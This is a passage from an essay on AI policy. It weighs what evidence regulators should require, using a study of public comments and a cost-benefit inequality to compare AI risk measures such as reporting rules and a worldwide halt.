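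*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, as some theories of regulatory capture suggest. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. So companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least through public comments. They could still influence policy by lobbying or by paying for the research that others cite. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to the comments, which may have hidden some of what businesses sent.

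The same study gives a reason not to make peer review a condition for influence. About half of the research that commenters cited was unreviewed, and every type of commenter cited some. A strict rule would exclude that half, including much of the newest work on a technology that changes every few months. It would be more useful to independently check the few claims that a decision depends on.

### Extreme stakes

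An alignment researcher may object, along the lines of Huw Price's argument, that claims about extinction should face a lower bar. This is partly right, and a simple inequality shows how far it goes. A measure is worth taking if

r × p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, r is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's cost. Putting a price on human survival is crude, but suppose L is $100 trillion. A reporting system that costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 10,000. If the loss were only $1 trillion, the probability would have to be above 1 in 100. So higher stakes do lower the bar.

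But the probability needed to justify action also depends on the measure. Suppose a worldwide halt would cost $5 trillion and remove half the risk. It would be worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. On these invented costs, both groups should want the reporting system, but only the worried group should want the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust such probabilities at all, but they support reporting too.

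Higher stakes don't increase r. Someone who proposes a halt has to show that it would reduce the danger and that countries would obey it, and a worse disaster doesn't make either more likely. Drastic measures can also create dangers. If a halt needed surveillance of every large computer in the world, the risk of handing that power to a bad government would belong in C, and it might be so large that the argument from extreme stakes would count against the halt as well as for it.

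### Doing nothing

The other objection is that a government that waits for evidence has already made a choice, because letting a company release a model relies on a judgment that the model is safe enough. The inequality supports this. If the reporting system is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person who opposes it because the danger is too small has to be at least 99.99 percent sure that the disaster won't happen, which is a strong claim that also needs evidence.

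This objection can go too far. Governments can't write a defense of every decision to leave a conceivable disaster alone, because there are thousands of them. If inaction always needed evidence, anyone could create work for officials by inventing a new catastrophe. A reasonable limit is that officials owe an explanation for doing nothing only once the people raising the danger have met the conditions for support, by stating a testable claim and addressing the best objections. Speculative alignment researchers and AI ethicists have each met that standard for some of their claims, while the stranger who warns of a deadly sequence of words has not.

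When the evidence for both acting and not acting is weak, it helps to choose the option that is easiest to undo. A reporting rule can expire after three years unless the legislature renews it. Permission to release a model can also come with a review date, but only if the company runs the model on its own computers, where it can quickly switch it off. Publishing the model for anyone to download should require more evidence, because the company can no longer switch it off.
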